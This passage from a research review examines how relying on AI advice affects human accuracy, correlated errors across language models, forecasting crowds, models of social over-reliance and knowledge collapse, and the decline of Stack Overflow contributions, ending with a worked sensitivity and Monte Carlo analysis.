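If the danger comes from everyone seeing the same advice, one remedy is to collect people's answers before they see it and then combine them with the AI's. Berger and colleagues tested such a procedure on the ten datasets in which they had measured how people respond to AI advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. This gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the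 disputed cases.

In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.5 points. The procedure's main advantage was making better use of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's advice.

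The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. The second person then rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer much more often. People and AI systems evidently tend to find the same cases difficult, so judging separately does not make their errors independent. Compared with giving advice, the procedure gained about 10 points on cases the AI got right and lost about 12 on those it got wrong. At those rates, the procedure would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

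The comparison also favors the procedure because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advice method used only one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra human judgment rather than from keeping people and AI apart. A fairer test would let the person with AI advice consult a colleague on disputed cases.

Combining separate judgments doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well human experts and AI models predicted the success of new ventures. Combining the best human's predictions with the best model's gave worse results than the model alone, as did every larger group the researchers tried. Simple voting works best when the members are about equally accurate, and if one is far more accurate than the rest, the other votes mostly add noise.

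### Several AI advisers

People could also avoid depending on one AI by consulting several. If independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a two-option question, three who all agree are right about 93% of the time. If the three are effectively copies of one another, the figure stays at 70%, even though the user sees the same unanimous answer.

Current models fall between these extremes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

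effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%) and about 22 percentage points below Kohli's estimate for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

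The effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on this dataset and two others, so people shared fewer errors than the models did. But the comparison is biased in people's favor because the researchers took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. A mistake that most annotators shared therefore did not count as a mistake.

Average correlation can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote or other method of choosing among their answers could therefore have been more than 94.8% accurate. However, the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, some of which may have faulty answer keys. *When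 LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions and biases from similar training data as possible reasons why models from different companies make the same confident errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with one another more often when they were wrong. As models improve, they also make fewer errors in total, so the number of shared errors can fall even while the correlation rises. But the remaining errors are the ones a second chatbot is least likely to catch.

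A less accurate adviser can therefore be more useful than a second good model, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. If two AIs each have a typical error of 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging their estimates lowers the squared error from 100 to 85. Averaging one AI's estimate with that of a person whose typical error is 15, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the AI's, lowers it to about 81.

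In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants received advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, including incomes, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

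Participants over-relied on the AIs much more when the AIs agreed. When all three gave the same wrong prediction about income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. When one of the three gave a different prediction, they kept it 60% of the time. The other tasks showed the same pattern, but disagreement among the AIs also made people less willing to follow a correct majority. Participants seem to have become more cautious in general, without getting much better at recognizing errors.

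Independent advisers would also disagree more often than users may expect. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. A majority can therefore be reliable despite frequent disagreement, and AIs on a panel that rarely disagrees may be making the same errors.

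Letting AI models consult one another improves their forecasts only if the models differ. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro review each other's forecasts on 202 questions. When the three had the same information, these reviews reduced a standard measure of forecasting error by about 4%. The same process did not improve the forecasts of three copies of one model.

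### Have AI errors reached forecasting crowds?

Shared AI errors can harm a human crowd only if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability forecasts. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while he cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

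The 0.77 correlation exaggerates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who always gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, even though 50% is the correct forecast, because the same unpredictable outcome enters both errors. The human figures also come from earlier research on different questions, so the gap between models and people is uncertain.

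To test whether AI errors had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the crowd's forecast just before that month with its forecast in February 2023 or soon after. The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, but also toward the truth, as expected when new information arrives. After he accounted for the movement toward the truth, a model forecast 10 points higher than the crowd's was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points toward the model's. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 points, so the result is compatible with no influence.

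It is also compatible with some influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Spiro estimates that it would have needed about 500 such questions. The timing also weakens the study, because few forecasters could have formed a habit of using ChatGPT within three months of its release, and the models whose forecasts he compared with the crowd's did not yet exist.

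Metaculus users are also unusually hard to mislead. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models (0.161), so they had little reason to copy an AI. The site publishes a median, which barely changes if only a minority of users copy one. A null result there is therefore weak evidence about people who know less than the AI they consult.

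A crowd of only AIs can sometimes match a human crowd despite shared errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But the study covered only 31 questions, too few to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

Spiro's last analysis concerns where the models' errors come from. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated the chance of a "yes" on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with so few topics the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But surprising outcomes on a topic would also make people and models look biased in the same direction, so some of the resemblance may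 not come from training.

If he is right, consulting an AI would do less damage to a crowd than the 101-person example implies, because the crowd was already making many of the same errors. It would also do less good, since an AI can correct a shared human bias only if it doesn't have that bias too.

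## Modelling social influence and the stock of shared knowledge

The calculations for juries and forecasting crowds take each person's reliance on AI as given. In a society, people may rely on AI more when they see others do so, and what they know depends partly on what others have worked out and passed on. Laboratory sessions leave out both influences, so researchers have studied them with mathematical models, which show what would happen if certain assumptions were true. Researchers would have to measure the assumed quantities before using the results as forecasts.

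### Seeing others accept AI answers unchecked

Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who repeatedly receive tasks and can ask an AI for help. This is an agent-based model, in which each simulated person, or agent, follows a few simple rules and the researcher observes what the whole group ends up doing. The AI's answer can be right (1 point), partly right (half a point) or wrong (no points). On each task, an agent compares three actions:

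- Solving the task alone pays the agent's own chance of success, minus the effort of working it out.
- Accepting the AI's answer unchecked pays the score the agent expects from the AI, minus the cost of asking.
- Checking the AI's answer gives the agent a chance to improve a partly right answer or replace a wrong one, but takes extra effort, especially on hard tasks.

Agents usually choose the action with the highest payoff, and they keep a running tally of how good the AI's answers have been. When an agent checks an answer, it learns the answer's true quality and adds that to the tally. Answers accepted unchecked are also added, but these entries carry less weight and tend to be too favorable. Agents who stop checking therefore learn slowly and become somewhat too optimistic about the AI.

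Biswas then connects the agents in a network. In one version, they also learn from their neighbors' experiences with the AI. In another, they see how many neighbors accepted AI answers unchecked on the previous task, which makes accepting unchecked more attractive. If all the neighbors did so, the payoff from accepting rises by s, the strength of "social proof". The table shows the results for a weak AI and hard tasks.

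| | Over-reliance | Share of tasks on which agents checked |
|---|---|---|
| Peer learning only | 0.303 | 29.2% |
| Peer learning and visible unchecked use | 0.513 | 0.4% |

Over-reliance here is an average over all tasks, with 1 for accepting a wrong answer unchecked and 0.5 for accepting a partly right one. The 80% follow rate in Shaw and Nave's experiments covers only consultations that produced a wrong answer, so the two measures are not comparable. In this setting, agents learned to expect about half a point from the AI, so accepting every answer unchecked would produce over-reliance of about 0.5. The 0.513 means almost every agent accepted almost every answer.

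Peer learning made agents' beliefs more alike without changing the average. If one colleague thinks the AI is right 40% of the time and another thinks 80%, and each moves halfway toward the other, both end at 60%, their original average. Biswas proves that this holds as long as people face similar tasks and the influential ones are not unusually trusting or cautious. When agents passed on opinions instead of experiences, and the best-connected agents began as the most cautious, over-reliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

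To find out when social proof could cause a sudden shift, Biswas analyzes a simpler version with only two options, accepting and being careful. If u is the share of people who accept unchecked, c the extra payoff from being careful and θ how consistently people choose the better option, a stable society must satisfy

u = 1 / (1 + exp[−θ(su − c)])

The right-hand side is the share of people who accept when they see a share u of others accepting. When one more person accepts, at most θs/4 others follow. If θs is below 4, each new accepter recruits less than one other, and the population has a single resting point. Above 4, a new accepter can recruit more than one other. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, for example, the share who accept unchecked can settle at 7% or 93%, depending on where it started. But with the same θ and s, two resting points exist only if c is between about 0.26 and 0.34,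 so a θs above 4 is necessary but not sufficient for a sudden shift.

The full simulation reached a θs of 6 without a sudden shift. Populations ended in the same state whether they started with high or low trust, and over-reliance rose smoothly as s increased. Agents differ in skill and trust, so they don't all change their behavior at the same point, and the advantage of care also shifts as they learn. Biswas therefore expects checking to decline gradually in practice, which would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

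Biswas also tested remedies at an s of 0.3, where over-reliance was 0.49 and agents checked 4% of the time. Making checking easier raised the checking rate to only 12%, while letting agents see when others checked raised it to 100%. But Biswas gave visible checking more than three times the strength of visible unchecked use, so the comparison doesn't show that visibility is the better remedy at realistic strengths.

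Biswas did not calibrate the model to data and presents its results as qualitative. An s of 0.3 means that seeing all of one's neighbors accept AI answers unchecked has the same effect on a person's choice as a 30-point rise in the AI's expected accuracy. That seems like a large effect, but an experiment could test it by showing participants different figures for the AI's accuracy and for the share of colleagues who accept its answers unchecked, then estimating how many points of accuracy would have the same effect as the colleagues' behavior.

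### How good advice could deplete general knowledge

In Biswas's model, the AI's quality and people's skills stay fixed while checking declines. The knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues concerns the supply of knowledge itself. It develops the mechanism in the earlier example of investing, where tailored AI advice removes a reason to learn:

1. Context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case, is worth nothing without general knowledge. A doctor who knows a patient's symptoms still has to understand the disease.
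2. Effort gives a person a private signal about their own case and adds a small public signal to general knowledge. The public signal is too small to affect their own decisions, so people choose their effort only for the sake of the private one.
3. AI advice replaces part of the private signal, so people make less effort and contribute less to general knowledge.
4. The next generation inherits a smaller stock, which makes context-specific knowledge less valuable, so it has even less reason to make an effort.

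Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge by its precision X, which is 1 divided by the average squared error. In each period,

1/X_next = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is effort per person, λ the public information that a unit of effort yields, I the number of people whose contributions a community pools, and Σ² how much the world changes between periods. Suppose X is 1, people add 0.25 and Σ² is 0.2. Their contributions reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.8, and change in the world brings it back to 1, so the stock is stable. If AI advice halves people's contributions, X falls to 0.92 in the next period. It would level off at about 0.73 if effort then stayed constant, but the smaller stock makes effort less worthwhile, so effort falls further.

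Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its payoff changes by 1%. The critical value is 4. When the stock X is small, keeping it constant takes effort proportional to X², so maintaining half the stock takes a quarter of the effort. The payoff from effort is proportional to √X, so halving the stock lowers the payoff by about 29%. With an elasticity of 2, people put in half as much effort, which is more than enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 6, they put in an eighth as much, which is too little, and the stock shrinks toward zero.

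An elasticity above 4 makes a trap possible, where a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it and one that starts with too little loses it all. More accurate AI advice raises the amount needed to avoid the trap, and beyond a certain accuracy every society falls into it. With an elasticity below 4, society cannot suddenly lose its general knowledge, but the stock still shrinks as advice improves and approaches zero as advice becomes perfect.

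Better advice helps each person immediately, so up to a point it makes society better off despite the smaller stock of shared knowledge. If a trap exists and a society pools knowledge very widely, the accuracy that is best for society is more than 80% of the way to the level that causes collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy would therefore have little room for error.

Better pooling of human knowledge always helps in this model. Each person's effort then informs more people, which increases the stock of shared knowledge and gives everyone more reason to learn. Better pooling also lets society tolerate more accurate AI advice before collapse, but once pooling is wide, each tenfold increase raises the tolerable accuracy by only about as much as the previous one did.

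### AI that learns from beliefs it has shaped

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin, Ozdaglar and Siderius, examines the risks of pooling knowledge through an AI. It uses the DeGroot model, a standard way to represent social learning, in which each person starts with one piece of evidence about a fact and then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of other people's beliefs. The paper adds an AI that trains on people's current beliefs and gives them a summary, which they include in their averages.

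Even without AI, such a society can reach the wrong consensus, because people listen mainly to their own group and a large group's evidence ends up counting for too much. Suppose a majority is twice the size of a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. If everyone gives the AI's summary 30% of the weight each time, the paper's formula produces these results:

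| | Majority's share of influence on the consensus |
|---|---|
| Ideal, in proportion to its size | 67% |
| No AI | 78% |
| AI trained in proportion to group size, updated slowly | 68% |
| AI trained in proportion to group size, updated quickly | 71% |
| AI with 90% of its training weight on the majority, updated slowly | 89% |
| AI with 90% of its training weight on the majority, updated quickly | 86% |

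An AI that represents both groups fairly can correct the imbalance, while one that over-represents the majority makes it worse. Fast updating weakens the correction, because the AI then trains on beliefs that the majority has already distorted. The main theorem covers the case where AI developers do not know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, no range of training weights improves the consensus in all the societies considered. If it updates more slowly, some weights do, though the last two rows show that slow updating does not make up for a badly chosen weight.

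Giving the minority extra weight isn't a reliable solution either. When people rely only lightly on AI, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately separated, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and fails if they hardly mix at all.

In this model, people are trying to learn a fact that never changes, so an AI that updates slowly never goes out of date. Where facts change quickly, such an AI would go out of date, a drawback the theorem leaves out.

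*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), an earlier paper, models a loss of variety in public knowledge. It assumes that people can either learn from the full range of human knowledge or pay less for AI-generated knowledge, which leaves out rare ideas. In the model, the public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent contributions. Peterson measures how far this picture is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

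People in Peterson's model can see that rare knowledge is valuable and will give up more to obtain it, which can prevent collapse if they are well enough informed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related simulation by Collins and colleagues that also lets people correct themselves. The simulation tests Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copied information goes out of date when few people learn for themselves. The paradox persisted when people could copy an AI that tracked the population's average, but disappeared when they learned for themselves after a copied answer had failed. People can do this only if they find out that the answer failed, and in ordinary AI use they often don't.

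### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity of effort on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the most important gap in the model. An elasticity of 4 means that people cut their effort by about a third when its payoff falls by 10%. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers and engineers would react so strongly, because licensing, liability and reputation also give them reasons to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where training requirements guarantee a minimum level of learning. Collapse may therefore be possible in only some fields, and a single elasticity for a whole society would hide the differences between them.

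The critical value of 4 also assumes that public contributions fall in proportion to effort, an assumption Acemoglu and colleagues relax in an extension. If a 10% cut in effort reduced contributions by about 5%, collapse would require an elasticity above 8.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and learns only for private benefit. Real societies also include experienced people whose main aim is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped raise children after their own childbearing years. Such people would keep contributing even if AI removed everyone else's reason to learn, so general knowledge could not fall to zero.

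The mathematics supports Robbins, since Acemoglu and colleagues show that any steady source of general knowledge that doesn't depend on ordinary effort removes the zero-knowledge outcome. The stock could still fall a long way if that source is small. The supply of experienced people also isn't fixed, because today's experts learned as novices by solving problems themselves. If AI leads novices to skip that stage, the steady source could disappear a generation later.

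Another criticism concerns the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. In mathematics, AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), as Acemoglu and colleagues note, and in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

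Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In one extension, AI also generates knowledge, and they name formal proof as a field where this works, because a computer can check the result. The stock then never reaches zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Even a small contribution from AI can sustain much of the stock. In the earlier example, people added 0.25 per period and kept X at 1. If human effort stopped completely and AI added only 0.05 per period, a fifth as much, X would settle at about 0.48.

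This reply is incomplete because the extension keeps AI's own contribution to the stock of knowledge fixed while its personal advice improves, although the same advances may improve both. Kallel and El Louadi show in a simplified version of the model that the stock can grow with AI accuracy if AI adds enough knowledge or makes it easier for people to share theirs. In another extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge, but pooling multiplies human effort and can't replace it.

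The assumption that AI adds nothing therefore no longer holds for mathematics. It is more plausible for knowledge that comes from experience and is slow to check, such as which treatments work in a particular hospital or how a local authority applies its rules.

Kallel and El Louadi also note that earlier warnings of this kind, from Plato's about writing onward, proved exaggerated. They treat this as a reason to start with lower expectations of harm, though not as a refutation, because earlier technologies stored and transmitted people's reasoning while AI can replace it. By contrast, Fetzer argues in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* that the model understates the danger because markets reward private predictions more than shared knowledge. Fetzer does not estimate the size of this extra effect.

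### Contributions to public question sites

Later readers can use the questions and answers programmers post on a public website, but not their private conversations with an AI. This makes sites such as Stack Overflow, the largest for programmers, a natural place to look for the decline in public contributions that the knowledge-collapse model predicts.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a fall of about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analyzed more than two million questions about 30 programming languages and found that, three years after the release, the number of questions was about 80% below the level that the earlier trend implied.

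The pattern across questions also suggests that AI is a cause. Languages with more existing questions, which gave AI models more material to learn from, tended to lose more. Among Python questions, the share that Han and colleagues' classifier rated as basic fell from 33.5% to 6.7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found the decline concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed active.

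The share of advanced questions has risen, but if Python questions fell by the same 80%, the number of advanced questions still fell by around a quarter, and the number of basic ones by about 96%. This is evidence that people freed from easy questions haven't started asking more hard ones, at least on this site. The loss of knowledge is probably much smaller than 80%, though, because many basic questions repeat ones that already have good answers.

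Part of the decline may have other causes, since some communities were weakening before ChatGPT. On a similar site for developers using the Ethereum blockchain, *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports a fall from 8,316 questions in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the share of accepted answers that came from the site's most established users had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. AI assistants may explain the fall in questions, but not the earlier loss of these experts. Their departure also shows that experienced contributors of the kind Robbins describes are not a guaranteed source of knowledge.

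Trends that began earlier can also produce false evidence of an AI effect. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities where people seek factual advice, on subjects such as law, money and computers, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

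Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. Before ChatGPT existed, communities for casual curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, were already losing about 18% of their posts each year. The 18.3% drop after its release (p = 0.002) is therefore not strong evidence that people had turned to AI.

They also tested whether AI-written posts had hidden a decline in posts written by people. The share of AI-written posts grew by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. A difference of about 5 points would have been needed to hide even the smallest decline that other researchers had reported for Reddit. A later comparison covering 2024 and 2025 shows a rise of 24%, but Google began to use Reddit's content in new ways during that period, which may have brought in more visitors.

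The Reddit result is compatible with the decline on Stack Overflow, because Ibrahim and Zaki studied a different site. It does show that people can keep asking questions in public even when AI can answer them. Programmers may have switched to AI sooner because they can test its answers by running the code. The evidence on Wikipedia is also less clear than summaries suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues as showing that people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well, but Ibrahim and Zaki say the same study found only "bounded effects" on contributions.

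Even if AI caused a decline in public contributions, society is not necessarily producing less knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, company documents and the data that developers use to train AI. In the model, this reasoning matters only if other people eventually benefit from it. A solution that a programmer finds with a chatbot is lost to others if the conversation stays private, but not if the AI developer trains the next model on it. The fall on Stack Overflow is therefore good evidence that AI has reduced public contributions in programming, but weak evidence that general knowledge is shrinking.

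### What studies can supply and what nobody has measured

The data on public contributions could help calibrate a model only if combined with measurements of its other quantities, and only some of those quantities have been measured.

| Model | Studies can supply | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas (over-reliance and checking) | The accuracy of the AI and of people alone; how beliefs change after feedback; how often people check | The strength of social proof; how people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of an error |
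| Acemoglu and colleagues (knowledge collapse) | The accuracy of AI advice; how much less effort people make during a session | The elasticity of effort; the public knowledge that effort yields; how fast that knowledge goes out of date; how much AI adds |
| *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* | The weight people give to AI advice; how divided social networks are | Each group's weight in training; how much of the training data reflects beliefs that AI has already shaped |
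| Peterson (loss of variety) | How much time AI saves and how much people expect it to save; how varied its answers are | The value of rare knowledge; how soon people notice that it is missing |

Some figures need adjustment before they fit a model. Laboratory studies measure the weight of advice once, for one question, while the model of AI aggregation applies it again each time people revise their beliefs. In Peterson's model, the expected time saving matters more than the real one, because people choose a source before they know how long it will take. Participants in the experiments by Yu and colleagues greatly overestimated the time saved, so people may choose AI as if it saved much more time than it does.

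The elasticity of effort is the hardest parameter to estimate from existing data. Suppose the 80% fall on Stack Overflow reflects an equal fall in effort. If AI halved the payoff from that effort, the elasticity would be about 2.3, which is too low for a trap. If AI reduced the payoff by only 20%, the elasticity would be about 7.2, well above the critical value. The elasticity equals the critical value when the reduction is 33%, and nobody knows whether the true reduction is larger or smaller than that.

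Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing how much teams contribute to shared documents and code before and after they get an AI assistant, in companies that introduce the assistants to different teams at different times. Researchers should count people who stop contributing separately from those who contribute less, and track several channels at once so that they don't mistake a move between channels for a drop in contributions.

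The result would still not be the elasticity in the knowledge-collapse model. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the critical value of 4 applies to the response of effort to its payoff. To convert one into the other, researchers would also have to measure how much AI lowers the payoff. They could do so by paying people for accuracy at several rates, with and without AI, and recording how long they work on each problem.

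Another proposed test is whether AI advice becomes less accurate once general knowledge shrinks, which Kallel and El Louadi expect and regard as the theory's most distinctive prediction. But the model by Acemoglu and colleagues treats the accuracy of personal advice as fixed, and allows general knowledge to vanish while that advice stays excellent. Continued good advice from AI would therefore not refute their model. A better test would be whether people with AI advice become worse at problems that require general understanding, such as recognizing when a standard treatment no longer works.

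## Carrying out a full estimate and judging published claims

Researchers can already estimate average accuracy on a well-defined class of questions, and say how uncertain the estimate is, because rough values are available for every input. Forecasts of social contagion and knowledge collapse, however, depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

### One class of questions from start to finish

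Suppose the questions concern consumer rights, such as whether a shop has to refund a faulty kettle, and the population is all adults in one country. The follow rates, 93% and 80%, come from Shaw and Nave's Study 1. The other inputs are illustrative.

In the central case, people take 100 of every 1,000 such questions to an AI, which answers 92 correctly and 8 wrongly. Without the AI, people would have been wrong on 23 of the 92 and right on 6 of the 8. If they follow the AI's right and wrong answers at the rates measured in the laboratory, they gain about 21 right answers and lose about 5. Right answers rise from 750 to about 767 per 1,000, an increase of 1.7 percentage points.

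| | Central | Unfavorable | Favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation rate | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| AI error rate | 8% | 25% | 3% |
| Alternative accuracy | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Right answers gained per 1,000 questions | 21 | 21 | 146 |
| Right answers lost per 1,000 questions | 5 | 54 | 3 |
| Change in accuracy | +1.7 points | −3.3 points | +14.3 points |

The unfavorable case could arise if people have a reliable official website and the AI confuses one country's law with another's. In the favorable case, people without the AI would guess, and would do about as well as Shaw and Nave's participants did without a chatbot. All three columns use the same follow rates, so the laboratory finding that people follow 80% of wrong answers does not establish whether the population gains or loses.

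The corrected follow rates of 85% and 59% give +1.6, −2.1 and +13.1 points, so the loss shrinks by more than a third.

These figures describe people who have just started using the AI. If the habit of asking the AI lowered their alternative accuracy by about 1.8 points, the central gain would disappear. The estimate needs no further discount for limited reach, such as the tenfold gap between overt and covert persuasion, because the consultation rate already accounts for it.

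### Which input matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on each input. The simplest kind changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges for the follow rates below come from Shaw and Nave's other conditions.

| Input | Range | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative accuracy | 90% to 46% | +0.3 to +4.3 points |
| Consultation rate | 10% to 30% | +1.7 to +5.0 points |
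| AI error rate | 25% to 3% | +0.2 to +2.1 points |
| Right answers followed | 67% to 93% | +1.1 to +1.7 points |
| Wrong answers followed | 80% to 58% | +1.7 to +1.8 points |

The result depends most on how accurate the alternative to the AI is. The share of wrong AI answers that people follow, which made the headlines, has little effect here because the AI is seldom wrong. It matters more in the unfavorable case, where lowering it from 80% to 58% would reduce the loss from 3.3 to 1.8 points.

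Every result in the table is positive, but access to the AI can do harm. This happens only if the AI error rate and alternative accuracy are both unfavorable, so the next table varies them together and gives the change in right answers per 100 consultations.

| AI error rate | Alternative right 46% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +48 | +21 | +7 |
| 8% | +43 | +17 | +3 |
| 25% | +28 | +2 | −11 |

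### From ranges to probabilities

Nine combinations show what is possible. To say how likely a loss is, an analyst has to give each value a probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure they developed for cyberattacks, and most of it carries over:

1. Ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them.
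2. Fit a probability distribution to each input. Murray and colleagues use Beta distributions for probabilities, because these cannot produce impossible values below 0% or above 100%.
3. Draw one value for every input at random, put the values into the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of results below zero is the estimated probability of a loss.

Steps 3 and 4 are a Monte Carlo simulation. Its results are only as reliable as its input distributions, and a distribution based on a published confidence interval is often too narrow. In Study 1, the 95% interval for the share of wrong answers that people followed is 75.9% to 83.4%, which a Beta distribution with parameters 356 and 90 matches closely. But that interval covers only chance variation within one experiment. In Study 3, with payment and feedback, people followed 57.7% of wrong answers, a value this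 distribution practically rules out. An input distribution for ordinary use should cover at least the whole range of results across conditions.

The inputs may also depend on one another. A small version of the simulation, which needs no computer, shows why this matters. Give the middle value of the AI error rate and of alternative accuracy a probability of one half each, and each extreme value one quarter. Three assumptions about how they are related then give different risks:

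- If the two are independent, the harmful combination of 25% and 90% has a probability of one in sixteen, or about 6%.
- If the questions might turn out harder than expected for people and AI alike, a high AI error rate goes with low alternative accuracy. With perfect dependence of this kind, a loss never occurs.
- If the questions might turn out to depend on local knowledge, which people can look up but the AI lacks, a high AI error rate goes with high alternative accuracy. The probability of a loss is then 25%.

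The average gain is about 17 right answers per 100 consultations in all three cases, so an analyst who reported only the average would miss the difference.

Correlation between the consultation rate and the other inputs changes the average. Suppose the rate is 10% with a probability of three quarters and 30% with a probability of one quarter. If it is independent of the other inputs, accuracy rises by 2.6 points on average. The average rise is 3.8 points if the higher rate occurs exactly when people's alternative to the AI is poor, and 1.7 points if it occurs exactly when their alternative is good.

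Murray and colleagues recommend modeling a shared cause directly when it is known. Here, that would mean drawing the difficulty of the questions first, then drawing both accuracies given that difficulty. When the cause is unknown, they suggest a copula, a function that links several distributions without changing any of them individually. They left copulas out of their own cyberattack model for simplicity. For a formula with five inputs, running the simulation under two or three plausible forms of dependence is probably clearer to readers than using a copula.

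Astronomy provides an extreme example of what single values can hide. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) consider nine unknown factors whose product is the probability of intelligent life arising at a star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine middle values gives one in a billion, which implies about 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion stars and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number of inhabited stars is still 100, because a few very high results balance many low ones.

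The accuracy formula has fewer factors and much narrower ranges, so a central figure is far less misleading. That figure still does not show the probability of a loss, which ranged from zero to 25% in the small simulation.

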